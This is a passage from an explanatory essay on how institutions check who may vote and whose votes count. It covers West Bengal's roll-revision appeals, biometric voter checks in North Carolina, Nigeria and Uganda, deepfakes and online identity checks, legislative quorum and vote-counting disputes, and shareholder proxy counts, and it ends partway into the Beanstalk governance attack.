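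The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices", because the responsible officer signed each one after considering the case. Two of these officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Four people sharing 4,000 notices over eight hours would have less than half a minute for each.

Local staff could have dropped the trivial cases, since many of them knew the voters personally. One said he had served a notice on everybody with a discrepancy, even of a single syllable, because "I will not risk it." His caution is understandable, since he would be responsible if he dismissed a flag and the voter turned out to be a fraud, while the voter would have to deal with any wrong flag he passed on.

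### Six million cases in six weeks

About 6 million cases were still open when the Commission published the roll on 28 February. By then the Supreme Court had transferred them from election officials to more than 700 serving and former judicial officers, who worked through them until early April. The officers kept 3.29 million names and removed 2,716,393, or 45%. The whole revision removed up to 9.1 million names, nearly 12% of the electorate, according to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026).

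The Hitavada's *SIR in WB* (2026) quoted the Chief Justice of India as saying, with approval, that the officers were deciding 175,000 to 200,000 cases a day. With 700 officers, that is an average of at least 250 cases each, or less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

The chief justice of the state's High Court complained that the officers had not given reasons for their decisions. Five removed voters later made the same complaint to the Supreme Court and added that they had received no notice (Jain, 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*). Without a written reason, an appellant has to guess which document was missing.

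### The tribunals and polling day

On 10 March the Supreme Court ordered the creation of appeal tribunals run by retired judges. The 19 tribunals began work on 13 April, ten days before the first of two polling days in the state election.

According to Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR*, the Court ruled the same day that removed voters could vote if they won their appeals by 21 April for the first polling day or by 27 April for the second. Those whose appeals were still pending could not. The Court reasoned that judicial officers had found these people "to be not genuine", which displaced the presumption in their favour, and that letting them vote in the meantime would undo the officers' work.

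This reasoning is sound if the officers' decisions were reliable. Only the appeals could test that, and the Court knew more than 3.4 million appeals were already pending. By the second polling day the tribunals had restored 1,607 names, about one for every 1,700 people the officers had removed.

India has no provisional ballot for voters missing from the roll. With provisional ballots, officials could have set the disputed votes aside and counted the rest. They would have needed quick rulings only in constituencies where the number of disputed ballots exceeded the winning margin.

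### How long the queue would take

The tribunals sped up over time, so any forecast of when they will finish depends on the months used. The Wire (2026) counted 82,782 decisions in the 150 days after the Court ordered the tribunals, or 552 a day. At that pace the whole queue would take more than 18 years, but the average includes a first month that the tribunals spent getting ready. By 16 September they had decided 126,194 of 3,831,429 appeals.

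| Period in 2026 | Decisions per day | Years to clear all appeals | Years to clear removed voters' appeals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March to 7 August | 552 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| 13 April to 7 August | 714 | 14.3 | 8.5 |
| 13 April to 16 September | 809 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 August to 16 September | 1,085 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

The last column assumes that removed voters filed 2.2 million of the appeals, but in August a lawyer for the petitioners told the Supreme Court that they had filed only about 0.7 million. The Court ordered the Commission to produce a breakdown, which Roy (2026) reported in *SIR did not affect electoral results; ECI opposes TMC plea* as 2,221,118 appeals from removed voters and 1,610,311 against the inclusion of other people. The same lawyer used the Commission's figures in November, so 2.2 million is the better number.

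The Wire had inferred from the lower figure that about 2 million removed people never appealed. By the Commission's count, the number could be as low as half a million, though it would be higher if some people appealed twice or had been removed at an earlier stage.

Removed voters had only 15 days to appeal. The new state government decided to keep paying welfare benefits to those who had appealed, and an official said that those who had not would get nothing. The Supreme Court had ruled in May that removal from the roll does not determine whether a person is a citizen.

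### How many removals were wrong

By 7 August the tribunals' decisions had put 75,443 people on the roll and kept 7,339 off it, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR* (2026). That is a 91% success rate, but it doesn't mean that 91% of the removals were wrong.

People with good documents may be more likely to appeal, and tribunals may take the simple cases first. The rate has also changed over time. In mid-May, ThePrint's *Bengal SIR* put it at about 61%, with the outcome of a fifth of the decided cases unknown. The decided cases were also spread unevenly across the state. In September, tribunals had decided only 595 of Murshidabad district's 748,216 appeals. The Wire adds that the official figures mix two kinds of appeal, so some of the 75,443 may be people who were already on the roll and stayed on it after a challenge.

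Even if all 75,443 were wrongly removed voters, they would make up only 2.8% of the 2.7 million. For most of the others, nobody knows whether the removal was correct. A random sample of 1,000 removed voters would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, and the tribunals could hear those cases in roughly a day at their September pace. The official figures include no such sample.

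The Wire also sorted the published lists of removed voters by surname and estimated that 70% were Muslim, compared with 24% of the electorate. Guessing religion from surnames is imprecise, but not enough to explain a gap that large. The gap does not prove intent, since a rule that penalizes variant spellings will affect some communities more than others.

### The Commission's defence

The Commission wanted to catch people who had claimed a stranger as an ancestor. Its affidavit listed two people with 200 supposed children each and seven with 100 each, too many for any real family. Critics accept that such cases deserve a hearing. Bose, for example, would have sent notices wherever 20 or more voters claimed the same parent, which by the Commission's figures meant about 50 parents in the whole state.

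The Commission also argues that judicial officers, not software, decided who lost the vote. This is true, and the officers did not simply approve the flags, since they kept more than half of the names. But the software chose who had to prove themselves, and officers with two minutes for each case could do little more than check the papers in front of them. The Commission has not treated their decisions as reliable, since it filed 1.6 million appeals against people they kept, a number equal to almost half of the names kept. *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals* (Shrivastava, 2026; a lakh is 100,000) reports that the Commission defends these appeals by citing the Supreme Court's orders.

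The Commission's best support is the ruling of 27 May, which upheld the revision as proportionate in a case that began in Bihar. The judges conceded that the process as first designed had raised legitimate concerns, but said a series of court orders had fixed them. One order required the names of about 6.5 million excluded voters to be published with reasons. In West Bengal, Bose says, the Commission never put the list of people with logical discrepancies online. The Commission denies that the removals changed the election result and opposes a request for fresh polls in 31 constituencies.

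### Removed voters first

On 23 November 2026 the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear removed voters' appeals first and postpone challenges to other people's inclusion, as Webindia123's *WB SIR : SC directs tribunals to prioritise appeals of deleted voters* (2026) reported. Lawyers for the voters had asked for this in August. The order defers 42% of the appeals without requiring new judges. The Court also told the Commission to add tribunals and find more convenient places for hearings. A lawyer for the petitioners said that about 93% of the appeals decided by then had gone in favour of removed voters.

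Roy reports in *West Bengal SIR* that the Court wants all the appeals finished before the 2029 parliamentary election. If that election falls in April, the tribunals must decide about 2,500 removed voters' appeals a day, more than twice their pace in late summer. Clearing the challenges as well would take about four times that pace. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reported in September 2026 that the Commission had asked for 42 tribunals and online hearings. If there are now 19 tribunals and the new ones work as fast as the old, 42 could decide close to 2,500 appeals a day. But Jagran puts the current number at 24, and if that is right, 42 would fall well short.

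Voters in Kolkata have much less time, because the city's municipal election is due in December. The Court gave the Commission one week to identify their appeals so that the tribunals could hear them first.

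## Checking that a person is who they claim to be

A voter on the roll still has to show that they are the person registered, because an impostor can use a real voter's registration and pass every database check. Officials therefore compare the person in front of them, or the mailed envelope, with something the real voter supplied earlier.

### Scores and thresholds

Software checks a claimed identity through a one-to-one comparison called verification. The election office stores a *reference* for each voter, such as the signature on a registration form or a fingerprint scan. When somebody claims to be that voter, staff collect a new sample. The software reduces both to measurements (for a fingerprint, the points where ridges end or split) and calculates a similarity score. As in record matching, a score above a set threshold counts as a match.

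Two samples from one person are never identical. Fingers get dry or worn, and people sign differently when they hurry. Strangers sometimes look or write alike. The match scores of genuine voters and impostors therefore overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

Suppose an office receives 100,000 mail ballots, 50 of them forged, and can choose among three thresholds. The rates are invented, but the pattern is general.

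| Threshold | Forgeries caught | Forgeries accepted | Genuine ballots rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 60%, rejects 1% of genuine ballots) | 30 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Middle (catches 80%, rejects 4%) | 40 | 10 | about 4,000 |
| Strict (catches 90%, rejects 11%) | 45 | 5 | about 11,000 |

Moving from a loose to a strict standard catches 15 more forgeries but also rejects about 10,000 more genuine ballots. Reducing both errors at once requires a better reference, a better sample or better software.

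A single threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. In a test of face recognition for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

Offices often make a strict identity check more lenient by letting people who fail it try a second method. If 10% of genuine voters fail a fingerprint check and 5% fail a face check, and the failures are unrelated, only 0.5% fail both. But impostors also get two chances, so if each check lets through one impostor in 1,000, the two together let through about two in 1,000.

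### Searching a whole database

When the software has no claimed name to check, it must compare a sample with everybody on file, which is called one-to-many search. If the software falsely matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers, an impostor who claims a particular name has a one in 100,000 chance of passing. Comparing the same impostor with all 500 voters of a polling station gives about a one in 200 chance of a false match, and searching a register of a million people should return about ten strangers.

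Nigeria's Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) needed such a search to find people who had registered twice. According to *Dashed Hopes* (2023), a report by the Nigerian election observation group Yiaga Africa, INEC invalidated 2,780,756 of 12,298,944 new registrations, including under-age and invented registrants as well as duplicates. Comparing every new registrant with the roughly 84 million people already on the roll would take about a thousand trillion comparisons, so a false match rate of one in a billion would still produce about a million false matches. Systems on this scale combine several fingerprints and a face image to make the rate far lower, but people still need to examine the matches.

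At the polling station the problem is easier, because the voter's card or name tells the device which record to open.

### North Carolina's signature trial

North Carolina's legislature ordered ten counties to try signature-checking software on ballots from the 2024 primary. The state already asked mail voters for two witnesses and a copy of a photo ID. *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (Brinson Bell, 2024), the state election director's instructions to the counties, specified that the trial would not affect whether any ballot counted.

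The State Board of Elections set one match sensitivity for all ten counties. Staff accepted every match the software reported without further review. The members of each county board compared the remaining signatures themselves in an open meeting, presuming that the voter had signed. They could uphold a rejection only if they found, beyond reasonable doubt, several obvious differences from every signature on file and no reasonable explanation for those differences.

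The software rejected 239 of 2,235 ballots, and only six of those also failed the manual review, according to the news outlet Carolina Public Press. The reviewers therefore upheld 2.5% of the rejections, and the software had rejected about one in ten of the signatures that looked genuine to them. Forged signatures are so rare that this alone would make most rejections wrong. Even the six may belong to the right voters, since a failed comparison doesn't prove forgery. But the reviewers' lenient standard could have let a good forgery through. Nobody rechecked the 1,996 signatures that the software accepted, so the trial measured false rejections fairly well but did not measure false acceptances.

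In Rowan County the software flagged 24 of 308 ballots, and staff thought all but one of the signatures matched. The average age of the flagged voters was 67. Mail voters are often older than average, but the county's elections director thought the handwriting was a cause, since it resembled the signature on file and was "just shakier or more sideways."

The reference signatures were also poor. Most came from driving licence offices, where people sign an electronic pad with a stylus, and the stored image may be pixelated or incomplete. Voters who had requested a ballot online had signed with a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen. The software was therefore often comparing an ink signature on an envelope with an electronic one.

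The trial cost over $450,000, or about $200 per ballot. Jay DeLancy, whose Voter Integrity Project had urged lawmakers to pay for signature software in 2018, concluded from the results that the software would not work for elections. Some small counties were happier, including Bertie, which had to review just one ballot by hand.

The harm from a false rejection depends on whether the voter can correct it. In the 2020 general election, officials in 31 states and Washington, D.C. compared mail voters' signatures, and 29 states let voters fix a missing or mismatched signature, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project's *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (2021). Texas, Mississippi and several other states discarded the ballots without giving voters that chance. If North Carolina's software had made final decisions under such a rule, 239 people would have lost their votes, at least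 233 of them on evidence that human reviewers rejected.

### Nigeria's fingerprint and face checks

In Nigeria, a handheld device called the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) determines whether a voter's identity is accepted. Under INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections* (2022), an official opens the voter's record by scanning the voter's card or typing part of the voter's number. The voter then places a finger on the scanner. If that fails, the device compares the voter's face with the stored picture. After three failed attempts, the voter may not vote. The official ticks a box marked "FA", for failed accreditation, and asks the person to leave.

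If a device breaks, officials suspend voting until a replacement arrives, and if none has come by the 2:30 p.m. close, voting continues the next day. A voter gets no such extension if a working device can't match either their worn fingers or their changed face.

The figures for how well BVAS worked in the 2023 general election measure different things. INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024) called its performance excellent. According to allAfrica, INEC's chairman put the success rate at 98%, against 29.2% for the card readers of 2019, without explaining whether he was counting voters or attempts. About 25 million people passed accreditation in the presidential election. If the other 2% were people, BVAS turned away roughly half a million, but if they were attempts, many of those voters passed on the next try. The boxes marked "FA" in the paper registers could settle this.

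Yiaga Africa's *Post-Election Statement on the 2023 Presidential Election* (2023) tracked devices rather than voters, using observers at a random sample of polling units. BVAS functioned properly at 89% of them. It malfunctioned and was fixed at 8%, and officials replaced it at 2%. Applied to some 176,600 polling units, those rates imply malfunctions at about 17,700.

In a rehearsal three weeks before polling day, the device refused voters whom INEC had moved to another polling unit without telling them, and it could not retrieve the biometric data of some people who had registered in 2011. Commonwealth observers blamed some polling-day failures on inadequate testing and limited staff training, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric device failures tainted credibility of Nigeria's 2023 elections*.

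The strongest argument for BVAS is that it also limits ballot stuffing. It counts the voters it accredits, so officials can see when a box holds more ballots than there were accredited voters. At 98% of the polling units in Yiaga Africa's sample, officials copied the number of accredited voters onto the result sheet. INEC cancelled results where votes exceeded accreditations and recorded zero votes where people had refused to use the device. These measures protect the total, but they also exclude the votes of honest voters at those units.

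Nigeria votes again on 16 January 2027, under an act that President Tinubu signed in February 2026 (OAL, *The Electoral Act 2026*). Under the new rule, if a BVAS device fails and has no replacement, INEC must cancel the poll in that unit, and must hold another within 24 hours only if the unit's result would substantially affect the overall outcome (CityLawyer, *BVAS and the Exclusivity of Digital Accreditation under the Electoral Act, 2026*). Voters in a safe constituency could therefore lose their votes if a device breaks. Before a state election in August 2026, the new INEC chairman said that BVAS took between 30 seconds and two minutes to verify a voter and that failures had become much rarer, but he gave no failure rate (Dada, 2026, *Mock Accreditation*).

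### Uganda's fallback to paper

Uganda handled broken devices the opposite way and had to improvise. It had bought 109,142 verification kits for 268 billion shillings (about $75 million), two for each polling station plus spares, according to The Observer. The Government of Uganda's *Electoral Commission (Adoption and Manner of Use of Biometric Voter Verification System)* (2025), which set the rules for using the kits, dates from 24 December 2025, three weeks before the general election. The rules required a fingerprint check at every station, with face recognition as the fallback, and set a penalty of up to three months in prison for presiding officers who did not use the kit. They did not cover what an officer should do if the kit would not start.

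On 15 January 2026, many of the biometric kits Uganda used to verify voters would not start. The Electoral Commission told officials that day, in *Guidance on Verification of Voters at Polling Stations* (2026), to begin voting at once with the national voters register. DW reported that one station outside Kampala opened four hours late. Opposition leaders accused the government of delaying the vote in their strongholds, which officials denied. The kits that did start didn't always recognise voters. *Fingerprints not found! Machine fails Museveni during Uganda polls* (Etyang, 2026) reports that the device at President Museveni's own polling station failed to recognise his fingerprints but then accepted his face.

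Nile Post's *EC Says BVVK Machines Worked in 16 Districts, Faults Logistical Challenges* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said the kits had verified voters without technical faults in 16 districts. Uganda has more than 130 districts, so even this defence does not cover most of the country.

Each fallback rule can be exploited. Under Uganda's rule, an impostor can get past the identity check if the kit won't start, because officials then return to names on paper. Under Nigeria's, someone who wants fewer votes from an opponent's stronghold has a reason to disable the device and delay its replacement. Officials could avoid both problems by giving the affected people provisional ballots.

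### What Aadhaar adds

Aadhaar, India's national identity number, is the largest test of fingerprint checks outside elections. More than a billion people hold one, and shops that distribute subsidised food use it to authenticate customers. In March 2018 the head of the agency that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services failed. Many of those people presumably got through on another attempt or by another route, so the share who went without the service is smaller.

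*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment covering 15 million recipients of subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand, where areas adopted Aadhaar checks in random order. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme. Benefits fell by about 10% among recipients who had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand. These recipients had no usable reference to be checked against, like the Nigerians whose 2011 data BVAS could not retrieve.

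### Remote checks and generated evidence

At a polling station, an official can see that the finger on the scanner belongs to the person standing there. A bank or agency that checks identity online receives only files, such as a photograph of a document, a video of a face or a recording of a voice, all of which generative AI can now produce.

An impostor who has photographs of the victim can generate a video of that face turning as the app instructs and feed it to the app in place of the camera's picture. The score is high because the software is comparing two images of the victim's face. A stricter threshold would reject more genuine users and few of these impostors. Services therefore add liveness detection, a separate test of whether the sample came from a living person in front of the camera. This test has its own threshold, and it also rejects some genuine users and accepts some impostors.

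People often cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played real and cloned voices to listeners, who mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time. The listeners recognised a generated voice as generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Automatic detectors struggle with fakes unlike the ones they were trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. A score that combines missed fakes and false alarms across all detection thresholds was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have improved a great deal since then,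 so these results are unlikely to overstate the problem.

Images of documents are no safer. In 2024 Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, bought a generated picture of an identity document and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's online identity check. A passport chip is much harder to fake because it holds data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, and a phone can check the signature. The photocopied ID that North Carolina voters enclose with mail ballots has no such protection, although a forger would still have to obtain each voter's ballot.

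### Personhood credentials

A cryptographic signature shows that somebody holds a secret key, so a convincing face does not help anyone forge one. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, proposed using such signatures to let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, would check in person that an applicant is a real human who does not already have one of its credentials. It would then place a credential on the applicant's phone. When a website asks, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. Each website sees its own pseudonym for the person, which stays the same on every visit. The site can therefore limit each person to one account, but neither the issuer nor cooperating websites can trace that person from site to site. The proposal assumes that AI systems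 cannot pass for people in person and cannot break the cryptography.

The most basic objection to certifying voters with the credential is that it shows only that some human is present, while an election office needs to know which registered voter that person is. An office could issue credentials only to people on its roll, but it would first have to verify each of them by the methods above.

The issuer also has to find people who apply twice. If it uses biometrics, it must run a one-to-many search, and a false match would deny a genuine person a credential. With several issuers, one person could collect several credentials. Holders could also sell or lend their credentials, or let an AI agent use them. Tying the credential to the owner's face or fingerprint makes that harder, but the check then depends again on a match threshold.

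Adler and colleagues raise some of the political objections themselves. People without documents or smartphones could be shut out, and whoever issues the credentials would gain power over who may speak online. The closest existing scheme, World, verifies people by scanning their irises. Kenya suspended it in 2023 over privacy and security concerns, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data.

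### After the ballot leaves the envelope

Officials can correct a wrong rejection as long as they still have the ballot and time to hear from the voter. A wrong acceptance usually becomes permanent once staff separate a mail ballot from its signed envelope. An investigator can still use the envelope to prove a forgery, but the vote stays in the total.

After the 2018 election in North Carolina's Ninth Congressional District, the Republican candidate led by 905 votes when investigators found that an operative working for his campaign had run an illegal operation to collect mail ballots. The State Board could not subtract the tainted votes, and in February 2019 it ordered a new election.

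In Britain, a court can order officials to trace a fraudulent vote after it is cast and strike it out. They can do this because each ballot paper carries a number, which officials record against the voter's entry in a list that they then seal. The secrecy of every ballot therefore depends on those seals and on the officials who keep them.

Elsewhere, an impostor can be caught only before the ballot is separated from the voter's identity. For a mail ballot, this can leave days, long enough to telephone the voter. At a Nigerian polling unit, it usually leaves a few minutes, from the BVAS match until the voter drops the ballot in the box.

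## Establishing who is present: quorum and recorded votes

A body that acts by vote needs to know which of its members took part and how many. A quorum rule sets the minimum number. Without one, ten members of a 400-seat parliament could pass a law. In *State of Texas v. Department of Justice et al* (2024), a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas reasoned that the rule stops a minority of members from passing laws that affect the whole nation.

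Suppose a club has 100 members and a quorum of 51, and 52 people sign in to its annual meeting. Two of them have not paid their dues and may no longer be members. Three more are listening by telephone, and another six leave before the vote. The number of members present is somewhere from 41 to 52, depending on who counts as a member, whether listening by telephone counts as presence, and whether presence is measured at the start of the meeting or at the vote. A program can count the members present only after someone has settled those questions.

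### Speaker Reed counts the silent members

For decades, the minority party in the US House of Representatives could block a bill by staying silent during the roll call. If fewer than half the members answered, the House treated itself as lacking a quorum, even though the silent members were in plain view. Thomas Reed, the Republican Speaker, ended this on 29 January 1890 by having the silent members recorded as present. When a member from Kentucky protested, Reed asked whether he denied being there. The House added Reed's practice to its rules about two weeks later.

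Importers of worsted cloth challenged the new rule in *United States v. Ballin*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as the tariff case about the missing section 30. They argued that the House had never validly passed a May 1890 act that put their cloth in a different customs class. On the roll call, 138 members voted in favour, none voted against and 189 did not vote. The 138 were well short of half the House, but the clerk had also listed 74 silent members by name, which brought the number present to 212.

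Justice Brewer upheld the act. He reasoned that the Constitution requires a majority to be present but does not say how to establish this. The House may therefore use any method "reasonably certain to ascertain the fact", such as a roll call, a count by tellers as members walk past, or a count by the Speaker or clerk. It may not ignore constitutional limits, and the method must be reasonably related to its intended result. Once a quorum is present, a majority of that quorum can act for the whole body, so 107 votes would have been enough.

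The Court would not consider whether the Speaker had misidentified some of the 74. More than forty of the names could have been wrong without destroying the quorum. Because the list gave names, any of the 74 could also object the next morning. That would not have been possible if a clerk or an AI system had recorded only a total in the minutes.

### Members who vote from elsewhere

*Ballin* let the House choose how to establish that members are present, but did not clearly let it decide what counts as being present. This distinction mattered after May 2020, when the House let absent members vote by proxy during the pandemic. An absent member named a colleague in a letter to the clerk and gave the colleague exact instructions for each vote. The rule counted both members towards the quorum.

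In December 2022 the House used this rule to pass a $1.7 trillion spending bill by 225 votes to 201. Raymond (2026), in *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules*, reported that 226 members voted by proxy. That left about 200 in the chamber, fewer than the 218 needed for a majority of the full House. Texas sued over one part of the bill, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act.

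The House won at first. Judge James Graves (2025) wrote for two of the three judges on a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. He found that the Constitution does not require physical presence and that the proxy rule was reasonably related to its aim of "majoritarian rule" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). *Quorum counting* (2025), a lawyer's post on the blog 600 Camp, summarised the reasoning as being that remote voting was a permissible way to check whether enough members were taking part, and did not redefine the quorum.

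In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated that ruling so that the full court could rehear the case (*State of Texas versus Pamela Bondi*, 2026). On 20 November the full court ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight. Judge Cory Wilson, who had dissented on the panel, wrote for the majority that the House controls its procedure but cannot remove the quorum requirement "by congressional fiat". The enrolled bill rule did not stop the majority from deciding the question, even though the presiding officers had signed the bill.

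Nobody in the case disputed who had been in the room. The judges disagreed about a definition, so a better record or counting system would not have made them agree.

Wilson's argument has force, because a House that could define presence freely could count members who did not know a vote was taking place. But his rule has the odd effect of making a bill easier to attack when the House keeps better records. The House presumes that it has a quorum until a member objects or a recorded vote shows otherwise, and it passes many uncontested bills by voice vote with a few dozen members in the room. Those votes leave no record of the missing quorum, whereas the 2022 bill was open to attack because the House had recorded every vote and every proxy.

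The majority also barred the federal government only from enforcing the pregnant workers provision, and only against Texas. According to Raymond, Graves, now in dissent, objected that the majority never explained why a defect in how the whole bill was passed should undo one small part of it.

Spain's constitutional court holds that members must be present to deliberate together, as well as to be counted. It allows remote votes in exceptional circumstances, provided that they express the absent member's own will. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 136/2025* (2025) found that the Catalan parliament had violated other deputies' rights by letting two absent members, Carles Puigdemont and Lluís Puig, delegate their votes to a colleague.

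### Two results for one vote

Even when every member is in the room, a body must decide when a vote ends. The US House failed to do so clearly on the night of 2 August 2007, when Republicans moved to send a farm spending bill back to committee with instructions to deny certain benefits to unauthorised immigrants. The Select Committee to Investigate the Voting Irregularities of August 2, 2007, made up of three Democrats and three Republicans, later reconstructed the vote from video, computer logs and interviews in its *Final Report and Summary of Activities* (2008).

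Members of the House vote by inserting a personal card into one of 46 stations and pressing a button. Late in a vote, members who want to change their vote fill in a coloured paper card at the front of the chamber, and a clerk types each change into the system, which takes two to ten seconds. The wall display refreshes every second and a half, but it lags behind the cards on the clerk's desk. The chair therefore normally waits for a tally slip, on which a clerk writes the total after confirming that every vote is in.

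Michael McNulty, the Democrat in the chair, twice began to read the result from the wall instead.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Yes–No |
|---|---|---|
| 10:50:05 | McNulty starts to announce a tie, then stops because members want to change their votes | 214–214 |
| 10:50:12 | Two Democrats submit changes to no | 212–216 |
| from 10:50:16 | Three Republicans submit changes to yes, and the clerk has entered two of them | 214–214 |
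| 10:51:25 | McNulty announces a tie and declares the motion lost | 214–214 |
| Less than a second later | The third Republican's change reaches the display, beside the word "FINAL" | 215–213 |
| Next minute or so | Three Democrats submit changes to no | 212–216 |
| 10:54:50 | John Boehner, the Republican leader, submits a change to no, which the clerks never enter | 211–217 |

The word "FINAL" angered members, but it had no legal meaning. It appeared at the third of five steps a clerk takes to close a vote, and the clerk could still enter votes after it. When the clerks reversed those steps to add the late cards, the system did not close normally. Staff cancelled the vote on the computer to move on and spent the night rebuilding it from stored data. Most Republicans walked out, and McNulty apologised the next day.

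Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, had been shouting for the vote to close while his side was ahead. At least six staff members heard him, but McNulty testified that he did not. McNulty also testified that he had worried about a new House rule against holding a vote open solely to reverse its outcome. The House deleted that rule in 2009.

The select committee agreed that the final total the House announced, 212 to 216, was wrong. The motion had passed 215 to 213 if the vote ended with McNulty's announcement, but had failed 211 to 217 if the vote stayed open for Boehner's card. The committee knew almost to the second when each member had voted, but it did not choose between the two totals. A chair's clear announcement normally ends a vote, but chairs also accept latecomers until the clerk completes the fifth step, and these two customs had never before led to opposite outcomes.

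The computer had added up the votes correctly, though its failure to close prolonged the confusion. The announcement was wrong because a man read out a number that was about to change.

### A deputy's mistaken vote in Madrid

On 3 February 2022 the Spanish Congress voted by 175 to 174 to keep a labour reform that the government had issued by decree. One of the 175 votes in favour came from Alberto Casero, a deputy of the opposition People's Party, which was voting against the reform. If he had voted no, the reform would have failed by one vote.

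Casero had permission to vote remotely because he was ill. He logged in to the chamber's internal website with a username and password, chose an option and confirmed it. According to his complaint, he noticed that the receipt showed a yes. He went to the Congress, and party colleagues told its president, Meritxell Batet, about the mistake after the call to vote but before the deputies in the chamber had voted. She did not let him vote again.

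The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 114/2024* (2024) cites a technical report that found no fault in the system. It also notes that Casero departed from his party's line in three other votes that day, and that his colleagues complained about only one of the four. Human error is the likely explanation.

Under rules from 2012, the president or a delegate had to telephone each remote voter before the vote in the chamber and confirm that the vote had gone through and which way it went. During the pandemic, when remote votes could arrive in large numbers, the chamber's governing board replaced the call with the password and the confirmation screen. A password shows who voted, but the call would also have given Casero a chance to notice that he had voted the wrong way.

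Casero argued that the 2012 rules still applied and that correcting his vote would not have disrupted anything, because nobody in the chamber had voted yet. The public prosecutor replied that deputies in the chamber cannot take back a vote, so a remote voter should not get a second chance. Letting members correct votes freely would also leave results unstable. This argument would be weaker in the US House, where members can change their votes until the chair closes the vote.

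The court rejected Casero's appeal in September 2024. It held that the password had replaced the telephone call, and that he had not personally asked in time to cancel his remote vote and vote in the chamber. Two months later, the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 137/2024* (2024) relied on that decision in a parallel challenge by Vox party deputies. The rule is clear and treats everyone alike, but Spain's labour law passed with an official count one vote higher than the number of deputies who had meant to support it.

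### Voting with a colleague's card in Kyiv

Ukraine's constitution requires members of parliament to vote in person. For years, many of them left their voting cards with colleagues, who moved from seat to seat pressing buttons while television cameras filmed them. The electronic system counted every card accurately, so a half-empty chamber could produce a comfortable majority. In 2018 Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down a 2012 language law, partly because deputies had voted for absent colleagues.

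Parliament made the practice a crime in 2019 and changed the voting equipment in March 2021. A deputy must now keep one hand on a touch sensor while pressing the voting button with the other. The two are too far apart for one hand, so nobody can easily vote from two seats at once. This limits the number of votes to the number of people seated, though the sensor does not identify them. The other deputies would probably notice a stranger.

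### Counting shareholders' votes

Company law, unlike the Fifth Circuit, generally accepts presence by proxy, so a share counts as present if its owner has sent one. Few shareholders attend meetings, so most companies could not otherwise reach a quorum. The difficulty is that shareholders' instructions pass through many intermediaries.

Cede & Co. is the registered owner of most listed shares in the United States, which it holds for a central depository. The depository passes the right to vote to the banks and brokers that hold the shares for their customers. The banks and brokers collect their customers' instructions, usually through a company called Broadridge, and send back totals. An independent inspector of election then adds these totals to the votes of shareholders on the company's own register.

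In a contested election, each side sends out its own proxy card, often several times, and only a shareholder's latest card counts. The inspector must therefore sort cards by date, and must also reject those with missing signatures. A broker that has lent out some of its customers' shares may report more votes than it is entitled to cast.

These details decided the largest contest of this kind, at Procter & Gamble in 2017, when the investor Nelson Peltz sought a seat on the board. On the day of the meeting, 10 October, the company announced that he had lost, and it later put the margin at about 6 million votes. In November the inspector's preliminary count had him ahead by 42,780 votes out of roughly 2 billion. Both sides then examined the cards and challenged individual votes. In December the inspector's final count put him behind by 498,312, but the company still gave him a seat.

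The winner changed twice after shareholders stopped voting in October. Between the last two counts, the margin moved by about 540,000 votes, less than 0.03% of the total. A shift that small would not matter in an ordinary contest, but in a close one the true margin may be unknowable. *The Hanging Chads of Corporate Voting* (Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, 2008) quotes a Delaware lawyer's view that a contest closer than 55% to 45% has no verifiable winner.

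Software can also cause shareholders to make Casero's mistake. The fund manager T. Rowe Price opposed the 2013 buyout of the computer maker Dell, but an automated default entered its votes in favour. A Delaware judge held the firm to the recorded votes, so it lost the right to ask a court for a higher price for its shares. It paid its clients about $194 million in compensation.

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

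Some online organisations use a program instead of intermediaries to certify votes. Their members hold digital tokens, and the program, which runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), counts the tokens behind each proposal. It has access to the exact number of tokens in existence and who holds them at each moment, and anyone can check its arithmetic. If a proposal gets enough votes, the program can carry it out without any official's signature.

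Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project that worked this way. People who deposited money in it received voting power in return. An emergency procedure let holders of two-thirds of the votes put a proposal into effect at once, provided that it had been open for a day. In April 2022 somebody used the procedure to take its funds:

1. On 16 April the attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer the project's deposits to the attacker, alongside one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine.
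2. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency through flash loans. A borrower must repay a flash loan within the same transaction, or the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so lenders ask for no security.
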